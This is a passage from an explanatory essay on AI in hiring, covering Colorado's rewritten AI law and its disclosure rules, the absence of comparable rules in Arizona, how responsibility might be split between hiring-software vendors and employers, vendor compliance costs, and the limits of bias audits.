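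The replacement instead requires employers, from 1 January 2027, to tell applicants before automated technology materially influences a hiring decision. Bright Defense's *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout* says employers must also give rejected applicants, within 30 days, a plain explanation of the decision and the technology's role in it. Many employers will probably copy the explanation that Humanly's software writes beside each score, even though it can be misleading. Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act* says the state's attorney general must issue rules on these disclosures by 1 January. That could leave employers very little time to prepare.

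Arizona has no comparable rule on AI in hiring, so the cook in Tucson would have to rely on ordinary discrimination law and, if the Eightfold plaintiffs succeed, credit-reporting law. She would probably never learn that she had a claim, because nobody would have to show her the score.

### Who should be responsible

Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". This objection is partly fair. If the Tucson restaurant adds a knockout question that excludes people with a disability for no good reason, Humanly may not know about it. But Humanly controls the scoring model, which the restaurant can't inspect. The restaurant should therefore be responsible for its questions and cutoffs, and Humanly for its scores. The EU AI Act roughly divides responsibility this way, while under the agent theory, courts must work it out from the facts of each case.

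The argument for making vendors liable is that otherwise nobody may be, because an employer can blame a score it doesn't understand and the vendor can say it hired no one. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) says that the court in *Mobley* acted partly to avoid such loopholes, and that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supported the theory that vendors can be liable as employers' agents. The firm also criticises the court's later decision on the age-discrimination collective action for relying more on the plaintiff's description of Workday's products than on Workday's evidence. That is a fair concern about a nationwide case, but at an early stage the vendor holds most of the evidence about how its software works.

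Compliance costs are a stronger objection for a company like Humanly. If documentation, testing and legal advice cost a vendor $500,000 a year, that would be about $4,200 per customer for a vendor with 120 customers, but only $43 for Workday, which has 11,500. Strict rules could strengthen the large suites and push small vendors to sell themselves. A rule that only required vendors to publish a standard test of their scores would cost much less.

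Bias audits don't measure whether a tool works. Software that scored applicants at random would be useless for hiring but would have an impact ratio close to 1. Title VII partly makes up for this by requiring employers to show that a tool with a disparate impact relates to the job. That requirement wouldn't apply to random scores that treated every group equally.

Vendors can also object that the law examines software more closely than people. A restaurant manager in New York who interviews every cook herself needs no bias audit, even if she turns down women twice as often as men. The women can sue her employer, but they would first have to find out what she was doing. Her prejudice affects only one restaurant, though, while a biased scoring model can affect applicants at every employer that uses it.
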